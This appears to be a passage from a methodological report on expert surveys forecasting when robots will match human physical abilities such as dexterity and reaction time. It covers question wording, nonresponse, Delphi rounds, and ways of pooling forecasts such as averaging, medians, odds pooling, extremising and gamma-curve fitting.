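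Men and women did not differ significantly overall, but men gave higher estimates than women in Britain and lower ones in Japan. British men averaged 46% and British women 38%, while Japanese men averaged 35% and Japanese women just under 38%. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Japanese men in expert positions often leave housework to their wives and so see little demand for machines that do it. Some of the men's written explanations did mention low demand and high cost. However, the Japanese gap is only about two percentage points in the ten-year forecasts, and splitting 65 people into four groups leaves few in each. The researchers also note that age could confound the comparisons.

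The average estimate was 42% among people in business, such as venture capital and marketing, 40% among academics, and 35% among people in corporate research laboratories and start-ups. The last group is closest to building the machines, and its estimates may be lowest because its members know the obstacles or because the others gain more from optimism. Most of the academics' estimates lay between 0 and 40%, but a minority exceeded 90%. Business respondents chose exactly 50% unusually often, perhaps to indicate that they didn't know.

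Individual experts differed from each other far more than any of these groups did. The most pessimistic expert averaged 9% across all tasks and the most optimistic 72%. On a panel of ten, replacing the most pessimistic expert with the most optimistic would raise the average by about six points, as much as the gap between the two countries. An organiser with a small panel should therefore worry about which experts happen to join at least as much as about national balance.

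The experts also had trouble keeping to the question. The instructions told them to consider only technical feasibility, yet many brought in cost, privacy, and whether parents would accept a machine looking after a child. One explained that what companies develop depends on what people are likely to use and can afford. That is reasonable, but it means the percentages mix two forecasts. A survey can separate them by asking first whether a machine could do the task and then whether households would have one.

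### Where people studied and which conference they attended

The best-known regional difference comes from the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by where they earned their first degree, as a rough guide to where they came from.

| Years from 2016 to a 50% chance | Asia | North America |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 30 | 74 |
| Full automation of labour | 104 | 169 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 41 |
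| Retail salesperson | 10 | 20 |
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 |

Seniority and number of citations did not predict a respondent's date for HLMI, but region did, with a gap of 44 years. The regional gap almost disappears for truck driving. Respondents had a much clearer picture of a driverless truck than of a machine that can do everything, and perhaps their background affects their answers more when the question is vague. If so, a precise question about moving blocks should show a smaller regional gap than a question about "human-level robots", though nobody has tested this.

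The gap has also varied between surveys. In *Thousands of AI Authors*, Grace and colleagues found that by 2023 respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI only 11 years before the rest. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), reports a 2018 survey that classified people by where they lived instead of where they had studied. In that survey, residents of North America gave earlier estimates than residents of Asia for all five scenarios. The paper did not test that difference, so it may be noise, but it is not safe to adjust a forecast on the assumption that Asian experts give earlier dates.

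The main finding of Gruetzemacher and colleagues concerned the conferences where they recruited respondents. In the summer of 2018 they approached attendees at random at two large general conferences, ICML and IJCAI, and at HLAI, a smaller meeting on human-level AI. They asked when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. They received completed surveys from 119 people at the general conferences and 45 at HLAI.

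The researchers used a regression to predict the logarithm of each person's median number of years, allowing for role, region and gender. For a single system able to do 90% of tasks, the coefficient for attending HLAI was −0.687. Since e^−0.687 is about 0.50, an HLAI attendee's predicted median was about half that of a similar person from the other conferences, for example 20 years rather than 40. The effect was about as large for the other 90% and 99% scenarios and weaker for the 50% one. People who travel to a meeting on human-level AI presumably think it achievable, and recruiting at a humanoid-robot conference would probably shorten forecasts in a similar way.

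Gruetzemacher and colleagues also concluded that HLAI attendees were less uncertain, because fewer years separated their 10% and 90% points. In most scenarios, however, that span was shorter by about the same proportion as the time to their median date. Halving the number of years to every forecast date would have the same effect, so these attendees were about as uncertain as everyone else relative to how far away their dates were.

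The survey also offers a little evidence on incentives. Company founders, who have the clearest interest in early dates, gave earlier dates than people in any other role for the 50% and 90% scenarios. None of those differences was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the pattern did not appear in the 99% scenario. Role, region, conference and gender together explained only 6% to 16% of the variation in people's median dates, so most of the disagreement, as with housework, was between individuals.

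### From a first answer to a revised one

Suppose an organiser wants dates for the manual-dexterity test with blocks and unfamiliar objects. The panellists should first read the resolution criteria and say what they find unclear. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten of their experts about draft tasks and questions before asking anyone for estimates. A form could then ask:

> 1. What is the probability that no machine passes this test before 2100?
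> 2. Name a year early enough that you see only a 10% chance of a pass by then.
> 3. Name a year late enough that you see a 90% chance of a pass by then, or tick "never".
> 4. Name the year by which you see a 50% chance of a pass, or tick "never".
> 5. What would have to happen for a machine to pass by your early year, and what could delay a pass until your late year?

Experts give their low and high estimates before their middle one to guard against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number they name. An expert who starts with 2040 may just add and subtract five years. Someone who first has to imagine an early success and a long delay is more likely to give a range that covers both.

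The form also lets the organiser catch contradictions. A panellist who gives a 15% chance of no pass before 2100 cannot consistently name 2070 as the 90% year, because that would leave only a 10% chance of no pass by 2070. The organiser should ask which answer the panellist meant rather than quietly correct one.

A questionnaire needs a separate box for "never". Müller and Bostrom provided one, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues instead treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never". By that rule, 15 of the 164 people who completed the survey thought at least one scenario impossible. Their "never" answers were left out of the numerical analysis, which makes a group look more optimistic than it is. If five experts answer 2035, 2045, 2060, never and never, their median is 2060, but without the two sceptics it is 2045. In 2023, Grace and colleagues kept such answers by entering them as 100 million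 years, and their results did not depend on the exact figure. Sceptics can be numerous. In a 2016 survey by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, recounted by Walsh, a quarter of 80 fellows of a leading AI association said that superintelligence would never arrive.

Reasons take longer to write than numbers, so some organisers ask only a few people for them. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked the experts with the lowest and highest estimates for each task and received 63 explanations. This is a good use of experts' limited patience, since extreme estimates are the most likely to reflect a misreading or private knowledge.

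In a Delphi study, experts see feedback from the whole panel and can revise their answers. In the UK–Japan study, each expert saw summary statistics for every task and the anonymous explanations, translated into both languages. They could then change any answer, and 57 of the 65 experts changed at least one. The average standard deviation of the ten-year estimates fell from 27.9 points to 23.9, but the difference between the countries remained.

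The OECD had less success getting experts to revise their ratings. After its first survey rounds, it held three-hour online meetings in which experts compared evidence, and then invited them to update their answers. Baret and colleagues report that nobody went back to the survey to do so, although experts had often said during the meeting how they would change their answers. The recorded ratings therefore did not reflect these changes of opinion. The simple remedy is to show each expert their answers before the meeting ends and ask them to confirm or change them.

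Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth (2026), in *AI Skills for Life and Work*, describe a Delphi study that the research company Ipsos ran for the UK government. It concerned the skills people will need as AI spreads, not robots' physical abilities, but its rounds are easy to follow. In February 2024, Ipsos held hour-long interviews with 22 specialists from technology companies, universities, trade unions, banks and other organisations. The team drew up a list of issues from the interviews, then asked the experts in a survey how urgently each issue needed government action and how likely various developments were within ten years. Eighteen people answered in April and May. They agreed that the skills of AI professionals would change a great deal, but disagreed about whether technical skills would come to matter less than non-technical ones.

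Beginning with interviews lets the experts raise obstacles the organiser has not thought of. In a study of dexterity, an expert might point out that fingertip sensors wear out after a few weeks of factory use, and the organiser could then add durability to the question. However, Clemence and colleagues do not describe a round in which the 18 experts saw one another's ratings and revised their own. The disagreement about technical skills may be real, or it may be a misunderstanding that such a round would have cleared up.

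Other methods sometimes work better than written rounds. Baret and colleagues recommend guided discussion for small, mixed groups facing complex questions, and simple averaging for large groups facing many questions. A panel of engineers, ergonomists and economists asked about dexterity is small and mixed, so one suitable method is the nominal group technique, in which people write down private estimates, discuss them with a facilitator, and then estimate again in private. The discussion lets an engineer explain a failed grasp to an economist, and the private estimates make it harder for the most senior person to dictate the result.

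### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

In a fixed-probability question, such as "By what year is there a 50% chance that a machine will pass?", the expert supplies a year for a given probability. In a fixed-year question, such as "How likely is it that a machine will pass by 2046?", the expert supplies a probability for a given year. Fixed-year wording produces later dates in practice, although a consistent expert's answers to both kinds of question would lie on the same curve of probability over time.

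In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half the respondents to each wording. The group that named years put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, while the group that gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Because assignment was random, differences between the people cannot easily explain this gap. Grace and colleagues saw the same effect in every timing question in 2016, and in 2019 *Forecasting AI Progress* reported timelines 57% shorter under fixed-probability wording, which asks for years. In 2023, wording made a larger difference (17 years) than studying in Asia did (11 years).

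Nobody has established the cause. In a fixed-probability question, respondents give the year by which they think the event is 90% likely, which nudges them to assume that it will happen. In a fixed-year question, they can give 60% for the most distant year without saying when, if ever, the probability would reach 90%. The years on the form may also serve as hints. An unsure respondent may give much the same low, middling and fairly high probabilities whether the choices are 10, 20 and 40 years from now or 20, 40 and 80.

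It is also unclear which wording is more accurate. Grace and colleagues give the two wordings equal weight, so their published date for HLMI lies between two quite different answers. Müller and Bostrom, Walsh, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for years at fixed probabilities, so their dates are probably earlier than fixed-year questions would have produced.

An organiser with a large panel should randomise the wording and publish both results. A panel of 20 is too small to split, so each expert can answer both wordings on separate pages, see the two curves side by side, and decide which to keep.

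### People who do not answer, and people who leave

Most people who receive a survey ignore it. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15%, even though it offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work. The resulting error in an average is easy to calculate:

error = share who did not answer × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not).

If 15% of the invited experts reply and put the chance of parity by 2040 at 40% on average, while the other 85% would have said 30%, the survey overstates the average by 0.85 × 10, or 8.5 percentage points. This error is hard to correct because nobody knows what the nonrespondents would have said.

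Uneven response rates can skew a survey towards enthusiasts. Walsh points out that 64% of the delegates whom Müller and Bostrom contacted from a conference on artificial general intelligence completed the questionnaire, compared with 31% of everyone contacted. These delegates supplied 72 of the 170 responses. Their median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, while the other three groups gave medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050. The median for the whole survey was also 2040, so it largely reflects the views of the group most likely to respond.

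Surveyors can keep the invitation vague so that people can't decide whether to take part based on their opinions. Grace and colleagues described their topic only as the future of AI progress. They also asked respondents how much they had thought about the timing of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Only 7.6% said "a great deal", so people preoccupied with the subject did not dominate the sample.

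Another check is to compare respondents with non-respondents using public information. Grace and colleagues did this for samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People working in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The next step is to see whether the under-represented groups answer differently when they do respond. Most of the traits examined had little connection with forecasts of HLMI, so the imbalance probably did not move the date much. This check cannot detect traits that nobody can look up, such as impatience with speculation. A shortage of industry respondents would be more worrying for a panel on robotics, because much of the relevant knowledge is held within companies.

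Paying experts helps get long surveys completed. When the OECD tested incentives on computer scientists who had already shown interest, more than half of those offered €800 completed a long survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship of a report. Each group had only 11 people, so the exact rates are unreliable.

Organisers also recruit panel members through personal recommendations. Of the 44 experienced scientists who replied to the OECD's first message, 34 had been suggested by experts already working with the project. Baret and colleagues stress the value of such referrals, but people tend to recommend colleagues they respect, and a panel built this way may be less varied and share its founders' opinions. An organiser can test for this by comparing the forecasts of recommended members with those of members found through conference programmes or company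 websites.

People can also skip individual questions, usually the hard ones. In the 2023 survey, on average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The lowest rate was 90%, for the question about when machines could replace AI researchers. If a tenth of a panel skips the dexterity question but answers everything else, the organiser should ask those people why before publishing the result.

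Panels that meet repeatedly also lose members. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, researchers wrote in 2019 to the 352 people who had answered in 2016. Only 84 replied, and the researchers could match just 49 of them to a usable earlier answer. Of those who replied, 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. Respondents from Asia had given much earlier dates in 2016, so losing them could make a panel's date move later even if nobody changed their mind.

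A repeated panel, unlike a one-off survey, gives the organiser a first-round forecast from everyone who later drops out. The best way to check the effect of dropout is to compare the first-round forecasts of those who stayed with those of the whole group. In 2016, the 49 who stayed gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062, compared with 2058 for all respondents, so dropout shifted the starting point on this question by only about four years.

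LEAP has kept far more of its members so far. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts in August and September 2025, which is 82% of the 339 members announced that November. The rate was 88% for economists, 83% for computer scientists and 75% for people in the AI industry. These percentages are approximate because some members may have joined after the wave closed. If industry members keep missing more waves than economists, the average will move towards the economists' view, and the organisers will need to report each group separately or weight the groups by their original shares of the panel.

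## Combining the answers into one forecast

The organiser usually wants to publish a single forecast that combines the experts' answers. The formulas for doing this are simple, but different formulas can produce dates years apart from the same answers. Suppose five experts have each given the probability that a machine will pass the dexterity test, with its blocks and unfamiliar objects, by each of three years.

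| Expert | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% | 95% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 85% |
| C | 5% | 30% | 70% |
| D | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| E | 1% | 3% | 10% |

If each expert's probability rises in a straight line between these years, A's reaches 50% in 2035, B's in 2040 and C's in 2050. D's and E's are still below 50% in 2060, and the answers don't show whether or when they would reach it.

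### Combining years

The mean year adds up the years in which the experts reach 50% and divides by the number of experts:

mean year = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) / n

The mean suits quantities that everyone can estimate and nobody puts absurdly high. It doesn't work for this panel, because D and E have no year to add. Extending their lines past 2060 would give 2067 for D and 2174 for E, and the mean would be 2073, later than four of the five experts' dates. If E ticked "never" and the organiser entered that as 100 million years, the mean would be about 20 million years away.

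Real surveys have the same problem. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 AI Impacts survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. Among respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL), the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. One "never" in every 130 answers is enough to produce a mean that large.

The median of the experts' years is 2050, the year given by expert C. D and E count as "after 2060", and their exact dates don't affect the median. The median can be found as long as more than half the panel reaches a 50% probability within the period covered.

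Adamczewski points out that taking the median of the probabilities gives the same curve as taking the median of the years. By 2050 three of the five experts have reached 50%, so the middle probability in that year is also 50%. (With an even number of experts the two can differ slightly, because each is then a midpoint between two answers.)

The median depends heavily on whoever is in the middle. E could go from 10% to zero without changing the median, but if C adopted B's view, the median would jump from 2050 to 2040. This is a serious problem when a panel splits into two camps. Adamczewski found such a split in forecasts of FAOL for 2080 and 2100, with one large group near 0% and another near 100%. With so few people in between, replacing a handful of respondents could move the median a long way.

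Quantile averaging extends the mean year to every level of probability. If Qᵢ(p) is the year in which expert i's curve reaches probability p, the pooled curve reaches p in the year

Q(p) = (Q₁(p) + Q₂(p) + … + Qₙ(p)) / n

Quantile averaging works for the full panel only up to 10%, because E's forecast goes no higher. For A, B and C, it works up to 70%. Their pooled curve reaches 30% in 2035 and 70% in about 2050, whereas averaging their probabilities gives 2034 and 2052. Quantile averaging generally produces a narrower forecast. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) notes that the two methods give the same mean, but that the variance from quantile averaging is never larger.

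Averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles give the most different results when experts disagree strongly. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) describes combining two bell curves with the same width but different centres. Averaging the probabilities can leave two humps, while averaging the quantiles gives a single bell curve halfway between the original two. If one engineer is confident of 2035 and another of 2065, quantile averaging produces a confident forecast of 2050, although neither engineer believes it.

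The method has nevertheless performed well in tests. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, cites one study in which it beat other common methods when the individual forecasts had large biases. But every expert has to give a year for every level of probability, and people who doubt that parity will ever arrive can't do that.

### Combining probabilities

The most common method, the linear pool, averages the experts' probabilities for each year:

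P(t) = w₁p₁(t) + w₂p₂(t) + … + wₙpₙ(t)

The weights w add up to 1, so equal weights are each 1/n. For 2040, the equally weighted average is (70 + 50 + 30 + 10 + 3) / 5 = 32.6%. The average is 9.6% for 2030 and 60% for 2060, and it reaches 50% in about 2053. D and E can be included because every expert has a probability for every year up to 2060.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and each number is the probability under one of them. It therefore suits an organiser who believes that one of the five experts understands the technology but has no idea which. It is less suitable if each expert knows something the others don't, because an average can never be closer to 0 or 1 than the most confident expert's probability.

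The geometric mean of odds gives more influence to extreme answers. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, o = p / (1 − p). The organiser multiplies the experts' odds, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), P = O / (1 + O)

For 2040 the odds are 2.33, 1, 0.43, 0.11 and 0.031. Their product is 0.0034 and its fifth root is 0.32, so the pooled probability is 0.32 / 1.32, or about 24%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that pooling the odds this way is the same as averaging their logarithms.

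The result is well below the average of 32.6% because E's 3% pulls it down. If E said 0.1% instead, the average would fall only to 32.0%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 24% to 14%. This sensitivity is useful if E has good reason to be so sure, for example from having tested every leading robot hand, but harmful if E just gives very low numbers to anything that sounds unlikely.

A single answer of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%, whatever the other answers are. Adamczewski could not use the method on the AI Impacts data because, in almost any year, many respondents' curves are practically at 0% or 100%. One remedy is to raise every answer below some floor to that floor and lower every answer above some ceiling to that ceiling. But the limits are arbitrary and greatly affect the result. With limits of roughly 10% and 90%, he got about the same curves as from simple averaging.

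The result also depends on how the organiser divides up time. Pooling the chance of a pass by 2040 directly gives 24%. Pooling the chances for four periods (up to 2030, 2030 to 2040, 2040 to 2060, and later or never), rescaling them to total 100%, and adding the first two gives 28%. The linear pool gives 32.6% either way.

### Pushing the forecast away from 50%

Extremising makes a pooled forecast more confident. In its usual form, the organiser multiplies the average of the log-odds by a factor a greater than 1:

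ln O = a × (ln o₁ + ln o₂ + … + ln oₙ) / n

Extremising by a factor of 1.5 lowers the panel's 24% for 2040 to 15% and raises its 64% for 2060 to 71%. This makes the panel look surer of its date, but the year in which the forecast reaches 50% doesn't change, because the log-odds there are zero and multiplying them has no effect.

Suppose two engineers start at 50% and each moves to 70%, one after seeing good results from a new touch sensor and the other after seeing good results from a new training method. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen both results should be more confident. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply to 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, or 84%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows more generally that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always suboptimal, because it does not combine the information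 the forecasters hold separately.

Multiplying the odds of a whole panel can go badly wrong. Extending the formula of Tammet and colleagues from two reports to n gives

O = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ × ((1 − π) / π)ⁿ⁻¹

where π is the probability that all the experts started from. If A to E all started at 50%, their answers for 2040 combine to 0.3%. If they all started at 10%, the same answers combine to 96%, because 30%, 50% and 70% then count as strong evidence in favour. Nobody knows what the five started from, and they have surely read much of the same research, so multiplying would count some evidence several times.

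Milder extremising has the same two problems. The log-odds formula pushes every forecast away from 50%, although 50% may be a poor starting point for a machine that doesn't exist yet. It also assumes that the experts have separate evidence. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) distinguishes what everyone knows, what each expert knows privately, and what all the experts know but the organiser does not. The paper also considers when to pull a forecast back towards the middle instead.

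Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which extremising improved scores in forecasting tournaments. Tournament organisers can choose how much to extremise by checking against events that have already happened, but no forecasts of dexterity parity have resolved, so an organiser would have to guess. Extremised figures should therefore be reported alongside the ordinary ones, not in place of them.

### Giving better forecasters more weight

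An organiser can also give more weight to experts with better records. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) treats a weight as a measure of how much the organiser trusts the expert, and both the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds can use such weights. One simple rule makes the weight inversely proportional to the expert's Brier score B, which is lower for better forecasts:

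wᵢ = (1/Bᵢ) / (1/B₁ + 1/B₂ + … + 1/Bₙ)

Suppose A to E scored 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10 on earlier questions about robots. Their weights are then about 10%, 14%, 19%, 29% and 29%. The weighted average is 23% for 2040 and 49% for 2060, so the panel's date moves from 2053 to after 2060.

Such weights are useful when the earlier questions resemble the new one and there are enough of them to separate skill from luck, but neither condition is likely to hold here. The only robot questions with known outcomes had short deadlines, which ambitious milestones usually miss. Someone who gives ten events a 10% chance each scores an excellent 0.09 if one of them happens. That score reflects sensible caution about next year, but it is little evidence of skill at forecasting 2060.

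The table compares the results for the invented panel. The last three rows use methods described below.

| Method | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 10% | 33% | 60% | 2053 |
| Median | 5% | 30% | 70% | 2050 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5% | 24% | 64% | 2054 |
| The same, extremised by 1.5 | 1% | 15% | 71% | 2054 |
| Average weighted by accuracy | 6% | 23% | 49% | after 2060 |
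| Average of gamma curves | 10% | 33% | 60% | 2051 |
| Average without E | 12% | 40% | 73% | 2046 |
| Average without D and E | 15% | 50% | 83% | 2040 |

The median probability starts below the average and ends above it, because a few optimists raise the average in the early years and a few sceptics hold it down in the later ones. Adamczewski found this pattern in all six AI Impacts questions he plotted. He prefers the median, mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities, but he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. For a small panel on dexterity, the average is probably the better main figure, since everyone's answer affects it, with the median published next to it.

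### How AI Impacts turns three points into a curve

The AI Impacts surveys use the linear pool but first turn each person's answers into a smooth curve. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Before fitting the curves, Grace and colleagues remove unusable answers. In 2023 these included 555 answers, from 206 people, that gave a lower probability for a later year.

They then fit a gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times, to each set of three points. If t is the number of years since the survey, the curve is

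F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ xᵏ⁻¹ e⁻ˣ dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ

Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 100%. The shape k controls how the chance of success changes over time. With k = 1, the event is equally likely in every year in which it hasn't yet happened. With a larger k, it is very unlikely at first and becomes more likely later. The scale θ stretches the curve over a longer or shorter period. A computer searches for the k and θ that minimise the sum of the squared misses:

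(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

If the invented panel answered in 2026, its three dates are 4, 14 and 34 years away. A's answers fit a curve with k = 1 and θ = 11.5 to within a percentage point. B's answers fit less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every possible set of three points. The best curve for B gives about 12%, 48% and 86%, where B answered 10%, 50% and 85%.

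In the next step, the researchers average the fitted curves:

P(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Grace and colleagues used this procedure in 2016 and read the published years off the averaged curve. A "median" date from these surveys is therefore the year in which the average probability reaches 50%, not the date given by the median respondent. To show uncertainty, they drew new samples from their respondents 10,000 times and repeated the calculation. The resulting band shows how much the average depends on who happened to reply, and is much narrower than the range of respondents' opinions.

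For the invented panel, the averaged curve reaches 50% in about 2051. This is two years earlier than with straight lines, because most of the fitted curves rise faster in the 2040s than in the 2050s.

Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the individual fits are extremely poor. He describes a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, for whom the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The squared error is small, but the chance of it not happening by then falls from one in ten to one in 5,000. Yet when he used curves that pass through all three points exactly, the aggregate hardly changed, so the gamma fit is a minor problem for the pooled dates within the period the questions cover.

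Beyond that period, the curve depends largely on the gamma formula. E's fitted curve reaches 50% in about 2180, although E gave no answer for any year after 2060. The panel's averaged curve reaches 80% in about 2100, although no one gave an answer for the decades between 2060 and 2100. In the 2023 survey, the averaged curve for FAOL reaches 80% in 2843. Half the respondents had given probabilities for dates no more than 50 years away, and at least 15% of those answered 0% for all three dates. Any curve that stays at zero for 50 years fits those zeros equally well, so they provide no information about later years.

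### People who think it may never happen

A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so anyone fitting one assumes that every respondent thinks the event is certain to happen eventually, including those who said otherwise.

How much this matters depends on the sceptic's answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years (in 2022 they used the highest year anyone else had given). With that value, someone who answers "never" at 10%, 50% and 90% gets a curve that stays at practically zero for many centuries, which represents their view fairly for any date a planner cares about. But another respondent might give a 10% chance within 20 years, a 50% chance within 60, and "never" for 90%. No gamma curve can rise that quickly and then level off below 90%. The closest one passes near the first two points and approaches 100% within a few centuries, missing the third point by only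 ten percentage points but removing the respondent's doubt from the data.

The remedy is to ask separately for the probability that the event never happens, as the form for the dexterity panel does, and to fit the curve only to the remaining probability:

Fᵢ(t) = (1 − nᵢ) × Gᵢ(t)

Here nᵢ is expert i's probability of "never", and Gᵢ is that expert's curve for the date if the event happens. Suppose A to E give "never" probabilities of 0, 5, 10, 30 and 80%. The average is 25%, so the pooled forecast can't rise above 75% and doesn't reach 80% in any year. The gamma method's forecast reached 80% in 2100.

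Discarding sceptics distorts the combined forecast more than any choice of formula. Dropping E as an outlier moves the date at which the average reaches 50% from 2053 to 2046. If the question had asked only for the year of a 50% chance, D and E might both have ticked "never". An organiser who treated those answers as missing would be left with A, B and C, whose average reaches 50% in 2040 instead of 2053, although nobody had become more optimistic. "Never" is a forecast, and an organiser should exclude it only for a reason that would also exclude an early date, such as evidence that the expert misread the question.

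### One date for three abilities

So far the example has concerned dexterity alone. Suppose the same panel's averages for the three tests are as follows.

| Test | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 50% | 90% | 95% | 2030 |
| Speed of limb movement | 30% | 80% | 90% | 2034 |
| Manual dexterity | 10% | 33% | 60% | 2053 |

The mean of the three dates is 2039, but reporting that as the year machines will match human physical abilities would mislead almost everyone. A company that needs machines with quick reactions could have planned for 2030, while one that needs dexterity has only a 30% chance of getting it by 2039, according to the panel.

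The date for having all three is the date of whichever comes last. If r, s and d are the probabilities that machines have passed each test by a given year, the probability that they have passed all three lies between two limits:

r + s + d − 2 ≤ P(all three) ≤ the smallest of r, s and d

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. For 2040, the limits on the probability that all three events happen are 3% and 33%. If the events are independent, the probability is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.326, or 23%. Tammet and colleagues give the matching limits for at least one of two events, which follow from the same reasoning.

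The combined forecast depends on how the three dates are correlated. Better motors, cheaper sensors and more investment would bring all three forward together, which suggests a figure between 23% and 33%. If dexterity always came last, the joint date would be the dexterity date, 2053. If the dates were independent, the joint date would be about 2059, because one of the other abilities would sometimes come last. The dates could also be negatively correlated, for instance if companies funded better hands by cutting work on legs, and the joint date would then be later still.

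All this assumes that a different machine may pass each test. If one unmodified machine has to pass all three, as in the example questions, the upper limit still holds but the lower one doesn't, because three specialised machines might each pass one test before any single machine passes all three.

The order of the calculation matters too. If one expert gives 90% to each of two abilities, another gives 10% to each, and both treat the abilities as independent, averaging first gives 50% for each ability and a joint probability of 25%. Calculating each expert's joint probability first gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. The second order is better because people who are optimistic about one ability tend to be optimistic about the others, and averaging first loses that pattern.

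The best approach is to ask every expert for the probability that machines will pass all three tests, as well as the probability for each test. These answers need checking because they can be inconsistent. In 2023, Grace and colleagues obtained a pooled forecast of 24 years for HLMI, which covers every task, but 27 years for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, even though machines can't do every task before they can do that one. Few respondents had a chance to notice the inconsistency because different people answered different questions. A small panel can avoid this if the form shows each expert their separate answers next to the joint one and asks them to reconsider whenever the joint probability is higher than the lowest separate one.

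## Comparing one survey round with the next

In the summer of 2022, the pooled forecast of the AI Impacts surveys gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Fourteen months later, the date was 2047. Many researchers may have changed their minds, but a published date can also move because different people answered, the questionnaire changed, or time passed. There is much less data for separating these causes in forecasts of robots' physical abilities, since only a few of the surveys' questions concern physical work.

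### What the surveys predicted for physical work

Three physical tasks appeared in all three rounds, and the 2023 round added a fourth, wiring a house. The surveys also asked about whole occupations, including surgeon and truck driver. The table gives the year in which the pooled forecast reached 50%. The last column shows how the typical respondent's wait changed between 2022 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval. The wait is the number of years from the survey to a 50% chance, and a minus sign means it got shorter.

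| Milestone | Abilities it mainly tests | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Change in the wait, 2022 to 2023 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | Manual dexterity | 2022 | by 2033 | −0.7 (−4.7 to +3.4) |
| Assembling any LEGO set | Finger and manual dexterity | 2024 | by 2033 | +0.4 (−1.7 to +2.6) |
| Winning a 5 km race on two legs | Speed of limb movement, with stamina and balance | 2028 | by 2033 | −3.5 (−6.8 to −0.3) |
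| Wiring a house | Manual and finger dexterity | not asked | 2040 | not asked in 2022 |
| Surgeon | Finger dexterity, arm-hand steadiness | 2053 | after 2053 | −5.9 (−11.6 to −0.3) |
| Truck driver | Reaction time, control precision | 2027 | after 2027 | +0.1 (−2.4 to +2.7) |

The 2016 dates come from Grace and colleagues, who reported them as numbers of years after 2016. For the last column, they used only respondents who had given years rather than probabilities, and discarded the earliest and latest answers before averaging.

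The second column is an interpretation based on O*NET's definitions, since the respondents gave dates for tasks and occupations, not abilities. The evidence is weakest for reaction time. Truck driving comes closest to testing it, but the hard part of driving is usually deciding what to react to. The race is also a poor test of limb speed, because a fast robot could still lose by running out of battery or falling over at a kerb.

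The milestones also set different standards. A laundry robot has to work as well and as fast as the median clothing shop employee, while a running robot has to beat the fastest people in the world. The LEGO question doesn't compare the robot with a person or set a time limit, but it rules out specialised hardware. For the wiring question, the machine gets a one-sentence instruction and whatever information about the house an electrician would get, and must do the job without further help.

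A task counted as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. For occupations, machines had to be both better and cheaper than human workers. Part of the thirty-year gap between the laundry and surgeon dates in 2016 may therefore come from the cost condition, which applied only to the surgeon, rather than from the difficulty of surgery.

Respondents also disagreed considerably, which a single date does not show. In 2016, those who had studied in Europe gave a pooled date of 2062 for surgeons, 15 years later than the date from those who had studied in Asia. For truck drivers, the difference was only three years.

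### Whether hands moved as far as minds

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for the two hand tasks hardly changed. For the other 29 tasks included in both surveys, such as translating, writing and playing computer games, the expected wait shortened by a median of 1.8 years, based on figures from Grace and colleagues. The largest drop was 6.1 years, for writing a bestselling novel or story.

The two surveys were about 1.2 years apart, so every predicted wait would have shortened by that much if respondents' expected dates had stayed the same. Instead, the date for the middle mental task moved about half a year earlier, while the date for laundry moved about half a year later and the date for LEGO a year and a half later. This fits the events between the surveys, which included the release of ChatGPT but no comparable surprise in robotics. However, the intervals are too wide to confirm the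 difference between mental and physical tasks. They are consistent with the wait for laundry having shortened by almost five years, more than the wait for nearly all the mental tasks.

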